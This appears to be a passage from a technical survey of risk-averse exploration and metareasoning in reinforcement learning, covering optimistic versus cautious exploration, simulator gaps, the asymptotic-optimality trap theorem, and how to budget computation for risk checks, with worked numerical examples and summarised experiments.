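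Missing a kind of failure also does more harm when the agent compares many actions, because it tends to choose an action whose risk it has underestimated. If each of ten independent estimates has a 5% chance of missing the main way its action can fail, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Repeating the search on the chosen action with a different proposal would catch some of these mistakes.

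### Failures that exist only in the simulator

Importance sampling corrects for the proposal but not for errors in the simulator's own probabilities. If each of the four faults really occurs with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the action fails 16 times as often as the agent estimates. If heavy rain causes all four at once on 1% of trips, it fails at least 100 times as often. A search for failures is also likely to find any crashes caused by simulator bugs, which may never happen on a real road.

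Innes and Ramamoorthy's model of a real detector's errors reduces the gap between simulation and real driving. It accounts for an obstacle's type, position and visibility, but not for the weather or the time of day, and it cannot represent the detector reporting an obstacle that isn't there. It also treats errors in successive images as independent, given the factors it includes. If something blinded the camera for a full second on one trip in a million, just as the car in front stopped, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻⁶ rather than 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

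A designer can replay the failures from the search in a more accurate simulator or on a test track, and discard those that turn out to be caused by bugs in the first simulator. But replaying failures cannot reveal dangers that the first simulator left out.

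## Whether to try actions the agent knows little about

An agent has to act in the real environment to find the dangers that its simulator leaves out. There, it must decide whether to try actions whose effects it cannot predict well. It never learns which of these actions are safe if it avoids them, but seeking them out may lead to accidents that a more cautious agent would have avoided.

Suppose a familiar action always returns 9. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that a new action always returns 10, and a 10% chance that it causes an accident with a return of −50. One trial will settle which is true. If the agent will face this choice N times and can continue after an accident, trying the new action first changes its expected total return by 0.9N − 5.9, so the trial is worthwhile if N is at least 7. If an accident would stop the agent permanently, the trial lowers the expected total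 by 5, however large N is, because each additional use adds as much to the expected loss from being unable to use the familiar action as it does to the expected gain from finding a better one.

An agent can also be too averse to its own ignorance. If it maximises the CVaR of its total return at α = 0.05, it will never try the new action, even when it can recover from accidents, because the worst 5% of outcomes all involve accidents. Over a million uses, it would give up a 90% chance of gaining an extra million to avoid a 10% chance of losing 59. RA-BAMCP has this tendency because it applies CVaR to model uncertainty and chance together. A designer may therefore want an agent that is averse to bad outcomes but willing to learn about actions it does not understand.

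### Optimism about unfamiliar actions

The best-known way to encourage learning is "optimism in the face of uncertainty", which means treating a little-known action as if it were about as good as the evidence allows. The agent then either benefits from the action or learns that it is bad. UCT's bonus for rarely tried actions works this way. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) cites exploration bonuses from as early as 1996. Around 2018, several groups used attitudes to risk or learned return distributions to direct exploration, but their goal was still a high average return, according to *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019).

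Keramati and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a policy with a good CVaR from as few trials as possible. Their algorithm estimates the distribution of returns for each action in each state, then shifts it upward. If F(x) is the estimated probability of a return of x or less, the shifted version is

F′(x) = max(0, F(x) − c/√n)

for every x below the highest possible return. Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and c sets the strength of the optimism. The shift takes the worst c/√n share of outcomes and moves it to the highest possible return.

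Suppose the agent has tried an action 100 times, and 10% of the returns were −10, 20% were 0 and 70% were 10, the highest possible. At α = 0.25, the CVaR is −4. With c = 1, the shift is 0.1, which turns every −10 into a 10 and raises the CVaR to 2. After 10,000 trials with the same proportions, the shift is only 0.01 and the CVaR is −3.6. The optimism shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, but α, which sets the agent's aversion to bad outcomes, stays the same.

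Keramati and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy in a problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough c makes the shifted CVaR at least as high as the true one, with high probability and for every α at once. They do not prove how many trials the agent needs to find the best policy, but the size of the shift suggests how that number depends on α. If returns span a range R, a single shift can raise the CVaR by up to cR/(α√n). Reducing the optimism to the same level may therefore take 25 times as many trials for the worst 5% of returns as for the worst 25%.

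They tested the algorithm in three simulated problems at α = 0.25. In the first, a machine passes through 25 states, and the agent can replace it in any of them. Replacement costs nearly 23 at the start and about 10 in the last state. Keeping the machine in the last state costs 8 on average, but that cost varies much more, so the policy with the best CVaR replaces the machine when it reaches the last state. An agent that chose at random would reach that state about once in 17 million episodes. The optimistic agent quickly learned the best policy.

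In the second problem, the agents chose HIV drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days. The optimistic agent again learned faster than two agents that sometimes took random actions to explore. In the third, the agents chose insulin doses after meals for virtual patients with diabetes. Keramati and colleagues tuned the algorithms on one patient and tested them on three others. The table gives the share of episodes during learning in which blood sugar became dangerously high or low.

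| Virtual patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The optimistic agent had fewer severe episodes than an agent that explored at random, because it learned a good policy sooner. But random exploration does not try to avoid danger either, so the comparison does not show whether a cautious agent would have had even fewer. Keramati and colleagues recommend their method for outcomes that are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

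With rare disasters, the same shift could do a lot of harm. The dangerous action from earlier sections returns −90 once in 1,000 times and 10 otherwise. Suppose the alternative always returns 9.5. At α = 0.05 and c = 1, the shift removes all the failures from the agent's estimate until it has tried the dangerous action a million times. The agent keeps preferring that action until about 1.8 million trials, by which time it has failed about 1,800 times. Even with c = 0.1, it would fail about 18 times before the agent came to prefer the alternative.

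### Seeking ignorance without seeking bad outcomes

O'Donoghue describes optimism as a taste for one kind of risk. The agent values an uncertain quantity X at

τ ln E[exp(X/τ)]

which equals μ + σ²/(2τ) if X is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². The average is taken over the agent's beliefs about its environment, so σ measures what the agent does not know. A smaller τ means a stronger preference for the unknown.

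Suppose one slot machine is known to pay 0 or 10 with equal probability. Another pays a fixed amount that the agent doesn't know, and the agent's beliefs about that amount have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. At τ = 1, the first machine is worth 5, because the agent already knows its average payout. The second is worth 5 + 4/2 = 7, which includes a bonus of half the variance in the agent's beliefs. The bonus disappears once the agent plays the second machine and sees what it pays. An agent that liked risky outcomes would instead keep preferring the first machine to a certain 5, no matter how often it played.

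The algorithm also learns τ. It gives the agent a second bonus, proportional to τ, for choosing actions at random. A smaller τ increases the bonus for uncertainty and reduces the bonus for randomness. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest total value while adjusting τ to make that value as low as possible, which keeps the agent from being more optimistic than necessary.

O'Donoghue proves a bound on regret, the total reward the agent loses while learning compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. With S states and A actions, the expected regret after T steps is at most proportional to

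σ √(SAT)

apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many steps therefore double the bound on the total loss and halve the bound on the average loss per step. The bound concerns average return, so an accident counts only through its effect on the average, and the number of accidents could be high. It also requires the algorithm to solve for the policy and τ exactly, which the neural-network version does not do.

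That version still explored well in DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent has to move right at every step to find the reward. The number of episodes a random agent needs grows exponentially with the size of the grid. With 100,000 episodes, an ordinary actor-critic agent, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their values, solved grids up to about size 14. Adding a simple bonus for uncertainty extended this to about 50. O'Donoghue's agent solved grids up to size 100, and the number of episodes it needed grew roughly with the square of the size. On 57 Atari games, a version that also reused old data needed about 1.8 times fewer frames to match the best median score of a similar agent without the bonus.

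Neither test penalises recklessness much. A DeepSea agent that makes a wrong move misses the reward and starts again, and an Atari agent can always play another game.

### How pessimistic estimates stop exploration

Pessimism can slow learning even when accidents do no harm. To avoid favouring overestimated actions, many actor-critic algorithms train two critics and use the lower of their two value estimates. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) explain that if the lower estimate has a false peak, the policy concentrates around it and the agent stops trying the actions that would reveal the mistake. They call this "pessimistic underexploration" and report evidence of it in Ant, a simulated walking robot.

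Their algorithm uses the lower estimate to train the policy and an upper estimate to explore:

upper estimate = average of the two critics + β × half the difference between them

Suppose two critics estimate the value of an unfamiliar action as 4 and 10, and that of a familiar action as 6 and 6.4. The familiar action has the higher lower estimate, 6 compared with 4. With β = 1, the upper estimates are 10 for the unfamiliar action and 6.4 for the familiar one, so the unfamiliar action ranks first. The agent can therefore try the unfamiliar action to collect data on whether its value is close to 10, without training its policy on the optimistic estimates.

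The agent also explores close to its usual actions. The actions in these tasks are continuous, such as the force on a joint, and the agent shifts its usual choice a fixed distance in the direction that raises the upper estimate. Ciosek and colleagues limit the distance partly to avoid catastrophically bad actions that would end the episode.

On Humanoid, the hardest of five simulated control tasks, the method scored 5,033, compared with 4,586 for Soft Actor-Critic, a leading algorithm. It also did somewhat better on Ant and about the same on Walker, while the results on HalfCheetah varied too much to tell which was better. When Ciosek and colleagues replaced the upper estimate with the lower one but still shifted the actions, performance fell on Humanoid and changed little elsewhere. Optimism therefore produced a modest gain, which they measured only in reward.

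*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes "pessimism annealing", which gives the policy extra credit early in training for actions with uncertain results. This credit then decays so that it does not distort the final policy. Trying uncertain actions first makes sense in a simulator, but an agent learning in the real world would take its biggest risks when it knew least.

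### Caution that relaxes with experience

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, use the opposite order. Their agent starts cautiously and becomes more willing to act on uncertain estimates. It can see which nearby states are unsafe, but it doesn't know how likely each action is to lead there. One part of the agent learns which actions bring reward, while another keeps a belief about their risk and decides which actions the first part may use:

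1. For each action in each state, the agent keeps a count for every possible next state. The starting counts express what the designer already knows, and each observed move adds 1.
2. From these counts, it estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state within a few steps, assuming that it takes the safest actions it knows afterwards. It also estimates the variance of its belief about that probability.
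3. It combines the two into an upper bound on the risk.
4. It chooses among the actions whose bound is within the limit, favouring those with high estimated reward. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest average estimated risk.

The bound is

average risk + √( variance × C / (1 − C) )

where C is the confidence that the agent requires. It comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with the given mean and variance. The bound is still approximate here, because the agent only has approximations of both.

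Suppose an action's estimated risk is 5% with a standard deviation of 3%, and the limit is 10%. At C = 0.9, the bound is 14%, so the agent rejects the action. At C = 0.5, the bound is 8%, so the agent may try the action. As C approaches zero, the bound approaches the average of 5%.

C falls as the agent visits a state more often, regardless of how many times it has tried each action there. After many visits, the agent may therefore relax its standard enough to accept an action it has never tried in that state, based only on the designer's starting counts.

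Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a grid where the agent had to cross a narrow bridge and slipped in a random direction 4% of the time. The table gives averages over ten runs with five available actions. The remaining episodes reached the time limit.

| Starting knowledge of the agent's movements | Risk limit | Episodes | Reached the goal | Entered an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 500 | 404 | 54 |
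| None | 1% | 1,500 | 506 | 418 |
| Weak | 33% | 500 | 424 | 32 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407 | 14 |
| Accurate | 0.3% | 500 | 421 | 1 |
| Ordinary Q-learning with a penalty for unsafe states | None | 1,500 | 415 | 991 |

The cautious agents did far better than ordinary Q-learning, but an agent with no starting knowledge entered an unsafe state in 28% of episodes under the strict limit, compared with 11% under the loose one. Such an agent starts by assuming that every action is equally likely to move it in any direction or leave it in place, so each action next to an unsafe square has an estimated risk of 20%. No action meets a 1% limit, so the agent picks one at random. If that action does no harm, its estimated risk becomes the lowest, and the agent repeats it whenever it returns to that square. In one square, the agent kept choosing to stay in place until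 it slipped out by chance. It would have to repeat an action about 95 times without harm to bring even its average risk estimate down to 1%.

Weak knowledge with a 1% limit gave the fewest failures, probably because the agent estimated its chance of slipping at 25% and stayed further from danger. But with the same settings and nine actions instead of five, the agent reached the goal in only 18 of 500 episodes.

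A second test used a version of Pac-Man, where the agent had no starting knowledge and a risk limit of 33%. It learned to win after being caught 77 times when it looked two steps ahead and 68 times when it looked three steps ahead, while Q-learning lost all 1,500 games. Looking further ahead made learning faster but hardly safer, because each run ended once the agent had won more than 75% of its games, so both versions lost about a quarter of them.

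The limit covers only the next few steps, so small risks can still add up over a whole episode.

### Why guaranteed optimality can destroy the agent

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) makes a more general argument for caution. It proves that, under an assumption about the true environment, an "asymptotically optimal" agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. This requirement seems modest, since past mistakes don't count against the agent. Even an agent in a trap meets it easily, because no policy could do better from there.

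The proof first shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it stops trying some course of action, such as driving off a cliff, after the fifth time, even though it keeps getting the chance. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth attempt, and then gives the highest possible reward forever. The agent has the same experience in both, so it never makes the sixth attempt in the second environment either. It therefore remains far from optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

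The rest follows quickly. If some course of action has at least a small probability ε of destroying the agent each time, and the agent tries it k times, its chance of survival is at most

(1 − ε)ᵏ

which approaches zero as k grows. Since the agent never stops trying, it survives only if opportunities to destroy itself stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act.

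The theorem assumes No Heaven, which means that the agent's prospects in the true environment never come close to the maximum possible reward at every future step. Otherwise the agent could stop exploring because it had nothing left to gain. The strongest version of the theorem covers agents that become optimal at every late step, and a slightly weaker version covers agents that become optimal on average over time. The theorem applies, for example, to Inq, an agent introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that explores more when it expects to learn more.

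The theorem depends heavily on the requirement that the agent do well in every computable environment. If a designer tells the agent that driving off a cliff never leads to paradise, that rules out one of the environments the proof relies on. The theorem also concerns an endless future and gives no estimate of how soon an agent would come to harm. The theorem is a good reason not to ask for this guarantee, but most working systems never had the guarantee in the first place.

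Many theorems about exploration avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption is unusually dangerous. An algorithm designed for the wrong kind of noise may do slightly worse than expected, but an algorithm that relies on this assumption may make a mistake it can't recover from.

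An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is about 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops trying the second action even though it might still give a reward later.

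#### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that it hands over control less and less often. The actions Mentee chooses itself may still be dangerous, because it can misjudge a situation while trying to earn reward.

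An experiment compared Mentee with Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than the other three agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

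This experiment put eager and cautious explorers in the same dangerous environment, but Mentee had help from someone who already knew the dangers. So the result is better evidence for the value of that knowledge than for the value of caution alone.

### When each attitude makes sense

The two sides mostly study different situations. In DeepSea, the agent loses little by failing and has a lot to discover, so optimism works well, but in the grid with traps, one mistake ruins the rest of the agent's lifetime. An agent that can recover from its mistakes should explore more freely, as in the example with returns of 9 and 10. Mitta and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Moldovan and Abbeel, whose definition of safety requires that the agent can always return to its current state.

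Designers can sometimes make mistakes reversible. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents try to arrange things so that a child may break an arm but not a neck. An agent learning to drive a car could practise on a closed track, at low speeds and with soft obstacles, but some dangers arise only at full speed.

With a good simulator, an agent can try every action in a fixed-budget comparison. It can also explore optimistically, even in a search like CVaR-MCTS, where the bonuses for reward and risk have opposite effects. The diabetes experiments used such a simulator. American regulators had approved its original version as a substitute for some pre-clinical trials, but that approval does not justify letting the optimistic agent start learning on real patients. The agent could instead learn a policy in the simulator and then act much more cautiously outside it, where the simulator's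 remaining errors matter.

Earlier data can play a similar role. In the bridge experiment under the 1% limit, even weak starting knowledge reduced failures from more than a quarter of episodes to about one in 1,000. Without it, the agent could not tell a cautious action from a reckless one, and a strict limit did not help.

The agent can avoid some trials if the untried actions are similar to ones it knows. But Mitta and colleagues point out that nearby states may not be equally safe. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² is 20 metres from an obstacle. From 60 km/h it stops after 17.4 metres, while from 65 km/h it needs 20.4 metres and crashes. An agent that recorded only "no crash" at 55 and 60 km/h would have no warning. If it recorded how far from the obstacle it stopped, it would see that distance shrink from 5.4 to 2.6 metres and could predict the crash at 65 km/h without trying it.

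## How much computation a risk estimate is worth

The earlier sections mostly assumed a fixed amount of computation and discussed how the agent should use it. RA-BAMCP, for example, always ran 100,000 simulations before its first action. But a car that simulates for too long may hit the obstacle before it decides how to brake, and in an easy case a few rollouts may be enough. The agent could instead decide after each rollout whether another is worth the time. Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning.

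### The value of computation

A simulation is useful only if it might lead the agent to a better action. The value of computation is how much further computation is expected to improve the chosen action, minus the utility lost by doing it. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1960s, when I. J. Good proposed using it to control search in chess. Around 1990, Russell and Wefald treated the choice of what to compute as a separate decision problem and tested this approach on Othello.

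This "metalevel" problem is a Markov decision process in which the agent chooses computations:

- The state consists of the results of all the simulations so far.
- The agent can run another simulation, at a cost c, or stop.
- When it stops, it takes the action that looks best and receives that action's expected return.

Hay and colleagues prove that under the best policy, the average number of simulations N is limited:

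E[N] ≤ (value of perfect information) / c

The value of perfect information is how much the expected return would rise if the agent could learn everything about its actions for free.

In a particular case, the number can be much higher than this average. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. If the agent simulates the second action twice and sees one success and one failure, the two possible success rates are still equally likely. This happens with probability 4/9 (the paper gives 1/3). If two simulations were worthwhile before, they are worthwhile again, so even the best policy sometimes uses more computation on a decision than the decision is worth.

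### Why one-step rules undervalue risk checks

Suppose a safe action returns 2, while a risky one returns 10 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. The agent's belief about the failure probability p is Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 0.1 and acts like a record of one failure and nine successes. The risky action's expected return is 10 − 110 × 0.1 = −1, so the agent prefers the safe action.

One more simulation cannot change the agent's choice. A success would lower the estimate of p to 1/11 and raise the risky action's expected return to 0, which is still below 2, and a failure would make the risky action look worse. A rule that considers only the next simulation would therefore stop simulating immediately. The table shows the value of larger batches of simulations, before subtracting anything for the computation they use.

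| Simulations | Chance of no failure | Expected return of the risky action after no failure | Value of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 47% | 4.5 | 1.18 |
| 17 | 35% | 5.9 | 1.36 |

All ten simulations succeed with probability 9/19, and the agent then gains 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 by switching, so the batch is worth 9/19 × 2.5 = 1.18. If the agent stops at the first failure, it runs about seven of the ten on average, and subtracting 0.05 for each leaves a net gain of about 0.83. Perfect information would be worth 2.17, so at 0.05 per simulation the best policy runs at most 43 simulations on average.

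Risk checks often have this form because each success is weak evidence of safety. An agent that favors the safe action needs several successes before it switches to the risky one, so a rule that looks only one step ahead assigns no value to the first success.

The one-step rule can also lead the agent to accept a risky action too soon. After 17 simulations without a failure, a failure in the next one would not change the agent's choice, so the rule stops the simulations even though the estimated failure probability is still 3.7%. At that point, ten more simulations would be worth about 0.13, and perfect information about 0.53. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy runs a simulation whenever the one-step rule does, so the rule can err only by stopping too early.

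The value of a check also depends on the alternatives. In another of their examples, one action returns −1.5 or 1.5, a second returns 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known return. If the known return is 0, only the first action is worth checking, because the second returns more than 0 either way. If the known return is 1, the agent should check the second action first.

### Approximations an agent can afford

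*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) studies agents whose surroundings may change while they think, such as a Mars rover in the path of a sandstorm. Solving the metareasoning problem, which is deciding whether to plan, takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to the end. This bound is little help to an agent that wants to avoid doing so. The agent would also have to decide how long to spend deciding whether to plan, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on.

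Lin therefore uses a one-step approximation. The planner keeps an upper bound on each action's cost and lowers it as it plans. The metareasoner assumes that in the next round, each bound will fall by the same random fraction of its last drop. Suppose two actions have bounds of 50 and 52, which last fell by 2 and 10. The second action then has a 75% chance of having the lower bound after the next round. Being able to switch to it would lower the estimated cost by 2.25 on average, so the agent should plan further if a round costs less than that.

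The tests used a 100 × 100 grid with winds. The table compares the cost of following the agent's initial policy with the cost of the best possible policy, which needs no planning time.

| Problem | Initial policy | Best policy | Result of metareasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random winds, various costs of thinking | 1,089 | 104 | Better than every alternative |
| Random winds, various costs of acting | 767 | 68 | Better than every alternative |
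| Thinking and acting expensive at the start | 979 | 114 | Large gain |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks | 251 | 66 | Little gain |
| The same, but easier to recover | 119 | 66 | Much better than in the previous problem |

In the fourth problem, planning for one to three rounds at the start and then acting was nearly the best policy. The metareasoner did well in many runs, but sometimes it planned for too long and the wind carried it to places from which it could hardly reach the goal. These runs raised its average cost and would matter even more for a risk-averse agent. Looking several rounds ahead did not help because prediction errors accumulated.

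#### Learning when to stop

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, avoid long predictions. They observe that the benefit of continuing lies between the value of one more computation and the value of perfect information, and estimate the value of a computation as

w₁ × one-step value + w₂ × value of perfect information + w₃ × value of perfect information about the relevant unknowns − w₄ × cost

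Their method learns the weights from practice problems, and the first three add up to 1. In the example with the safe action, the one-step value is 0 and the other two values are both 2.17. Even if w₂ and w₃ add up to only 0.1, the estimated benefit is 0.22, so the agent would start simulating if the cost were below 0.22/w₄.

In a task with a single yes-or-no prediction, the learned rule scored at most 5.2% less than the best policy and, on average, about 20% more than the one-step rule. The table gives the scores in two harder tasks, after subtracting a penalty for computation. Hay and colleagues' "blinkered" rule looks many steps ahead but considers simulating only one action at a time.

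| Rule | Choosing among 2 to 5 actions | Planning in a tree, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for large trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One-step | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.74 |

The last row is weak evidence against fixed budgets because that rule always used the maximum budget, however heavily computation was penalized. Callaway and colleagues did not report results for a fixed budget chosen to suit each penalty, which would have been a fairer comparison.

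They also tested the method on a problem where failures are rare but carry a large penalty. An emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and each simulation of one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits, so the manager should evacuate any city with more than a 5% chance of serious damage. The initial estimate is 10%. One simulation without damage lowers it to 5%, where the two choices are equally good, so a one-step rule assigns no value to the first simulation of any city. A second simulation without damage lowers the estimate to 3.3%, below the threshold for evacuating.

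The learned rule led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. Choosing each simulation took 1 to 3 milliseconds, so metareasoning used almost none of the 24 hours. A planner whose rollouts take a fraction of a millisecond would spend longer choosing each rollout this way than running it.

### Values inside a search tree

A tree search has to estimate the value of actions that lead to further choices. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) illustrates this with two rooms, one with two boxes and one with five. The agent chooses a room and then opens one box. Suppose each box contains 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the agent must choose a box blindly, both rooms are worth 5. If it can see what every box in the room contains before choosing one, the first room is worth 7.5 and the second 9.7.

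The blind figure is a static value, calculated as if the agent will do no more computing. The other is a dynamic value, calculated as if the agent will resolve all its remaining uncertainty before it makes its later choices. If the agent can do a limited amount of further computing, the true value lies between the two. For a car, the dynamic value of slowing down now is higher if doing so leaves time for more simulations before the next decision.

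The search picks the simulation that most increases the expected value of the best action at the root. In *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018), searches of this kind did better than, or about as well as, the best alternative in artificial trees and peg solitaire. But they still pick simulations one at a time. The example with the safe action has no later choices, so the static and dynamic values are the same, and the search would stop before its first simulation.

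### Sharing a deadline

A constant penalty per simulation models a deadline poorly, because a minute of planning matters little with an hour left but can make an agent miss the deadline when only a minute remains. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot with several outline plans. The robot has to work out the detailed movements for one of them and carry them out before a deadline, without knowing how long either step will take. The aim is to maximise the probability of finishing in time, so this is one of the few studies of metareasoning that minimise a failure probability.

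They prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm finds it quickly in every large problem. Their approximation, DP_Rerun, picks the plan that would be most likely to succeed if it received all the remaining planning time. It works on that plan for one time step, then recalculates. The table gives the share of 100 attempts that met the deadline.

| Method | Five small problems | Navigation | Moving objects |
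|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over allocations | 71% to 98% | 25% | 15% |
| DP_Rerun | 67% to 94% | 48% | 53% |
| Plan with the shortest average time | 34% to 92% | 43% | 48% |
| Policy trained on 10,000 attempts | 10% to 79% | 42% | 10% |
| Each plan in turn | 37% to 70% | 0% | 0% |

Tree search came first in the small problems because the researchers gave it as much computing time as it needed. When it had only as much time as DP_Rerun, its performance fell sharply. In the two larger problems, it did worse than the simple average-time rule even though it used an average of 21 and 45 seconds. DP_Rerun's lead over the average-time rule in those problems is within the margin of error, which is about 9 percentage points.

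The average-time rule did badly in three small problems where times occasionally ran very long. Suppose the deadline is 10 steps away. One plan takes 2 steps 70% of the time and 20 steps otherwise, for an average of 7.4, while another always takes 9. The rule picks the first plan and misses the deadline 30% of the time.

### Settling for a good enough action

The agent can also save effort by accepting less than the best. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, give it a mathematical form, in which the agent maximises

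expected reward − λ × information

The information term measures how strongly the agent's choice depends on the details of its beliefs about its environment, and λ sets the penalty per unit of that information. In the paper's simulation, three actions have estimated values of −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. When λ is small, the agent explores all three. As λ rises, it drops the worst action, then the middle one, until it always takes the action with the highest estimate.

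When using information is penalized very heavily, their algorithm chooses actions at random. This probably results from running it for a limited number of iterations, since always taking the third action also uses no information and earns more reward.

In *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to neural networks and tested it on three joined versions of RiverSwim, where the river with the strongest current leads to the largest reward. Depending on the setting, the agent settled for an easier river or learned to swim the hardest one. With one setting, it learned the best policy faster than a standard agent that always aimed for that policy.

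Satisficing reduces how much the agent has to learn from its environment, but this algorithm needs more computation per step than the standard one, and the designer has to tune its setting for each problem. Its test for whether an action is good enough also uses expected return, so the dangerous action from earlier sections, with a mean of 9.9, would easily pass. A risk-averse version could stop at the first action it finds with an acceptable reward and a CVaR above some minimum.

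### When the aim is CVaR or a limit on risk

Most of this theory assumes that the agent maximises expected reward. One-step rules work even less well when there is a limit on risk. Suppose the agent in the first example may take the risky action only if its estimated failure probability is at most 1%. It then needs 90 simulations in a row without a failure instead of four, and a one-step rule assigns no value to any of the first 89. The chance of 90 simulations without a failure is 1 in 11, and the risky action's expected return would then be 8.9, so the batch is worth about 0.63. If the agent stops at the first failure, it runs about 22 simulations on average.

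Under CVaR at α = 0.05, the risky action overtakes the safe one only after 266 simulations without a failure, which has about a 3% chance of happening. The value of perfect information, averaged over what the agent might learn, falls from 2.17 to 0.13. So a strongly risk-averse agent that already has a decent safe action has little reason to investigate a doubtful one.

Averaging CVaR over possible results can also make useless simulations look valuable. Suppose an agent has only one action, which is equally likely to be one that never fails or one that fails 20% of the time. The returns are again 10 for success and −100 for failure. The overall failure probability is 10%, so the CVaR is −100. If simulations revealed the true failure rate, the CVaR would become either 10 or −100, which average −45. The agent appears to gain 55, although it will take the same action either way. Expected returns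 don't have this problem, because new results don't change an action's expected return on average.

The agent can avoid the mistake by applying CVaR once to the whole process of simulating and then acting. But in the example with the safe action, this gives simulation no value. The agent would still get the safe 2 in far more than 5% of cases, so its worst 5% of outcomes could not average more than 2, which it can get without simulating.

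Recent work on planning under risk deals more with where to simulate than with when to stop. Pariente and Indelman, for example, base their exploration on error bounds for CVaR instead of the usual bounds for means. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) replaces the cost of each step with its CVaR but still minimises the expected total. Any standard planner can then work unchanged, and metareasoning methods designed for expected reward should too. The paper warns that this can understate the risk of a whole episode when high costs tend to occur together. It does not analyse tree searches that adapt their sampling, leaving that for future work.

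### The case for a fixed budget

Metareasoning uses time that the agent could spend on simulations. Sezener argues that perfect metareasoning would often do worse than none because it takes more time than it saves, but that a small amount can do better than either. If the budget is fixed, the agent does not have to compute it during a decision.

Learned budgets reduce this overhead by moving most of the computation to training. Two examples from 2026 are *When to Plan* and *Finding the Time to Think*. *When to Plan* trains an agent to choose between a fast controller and a slower planner, and measures both planning and acting in time. If each step takes half a time unit to plan and one unit to carry out, a four-step plan takes 6 units in total, so planning is worthwhile if the fast controller would need more than 6. To include a crash in this comparison, the designer has to convert it into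 lost time.

*Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026) trains a policy to choose how long a robot plans and how much of each plan it carries out before replanning. This helped when difficulty varied, such as when a robot moved from open space toward obstacles. In a task where the robot pushed objects across a surface, difficulty hardly varied, and the policy converged to a constant budget that performed as well as the best fixed one.

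A fixed budget also gives some protection against wrong beliefs. Suppose the agent's belief about the risky action's failure rate is Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%, but the true rate is 20%. The agent calculates that perfect information is worth less than 0.0006. If each simulation carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent runs none and takes an action with a true expected return of −12. A fixed budget of 100 simulations would carry a total penalty of only 0.1 and would lead the agent to reject the action about 95% of the time. The designer could require these 100 simulations before any risky action and let the agent decide only whether to run more.
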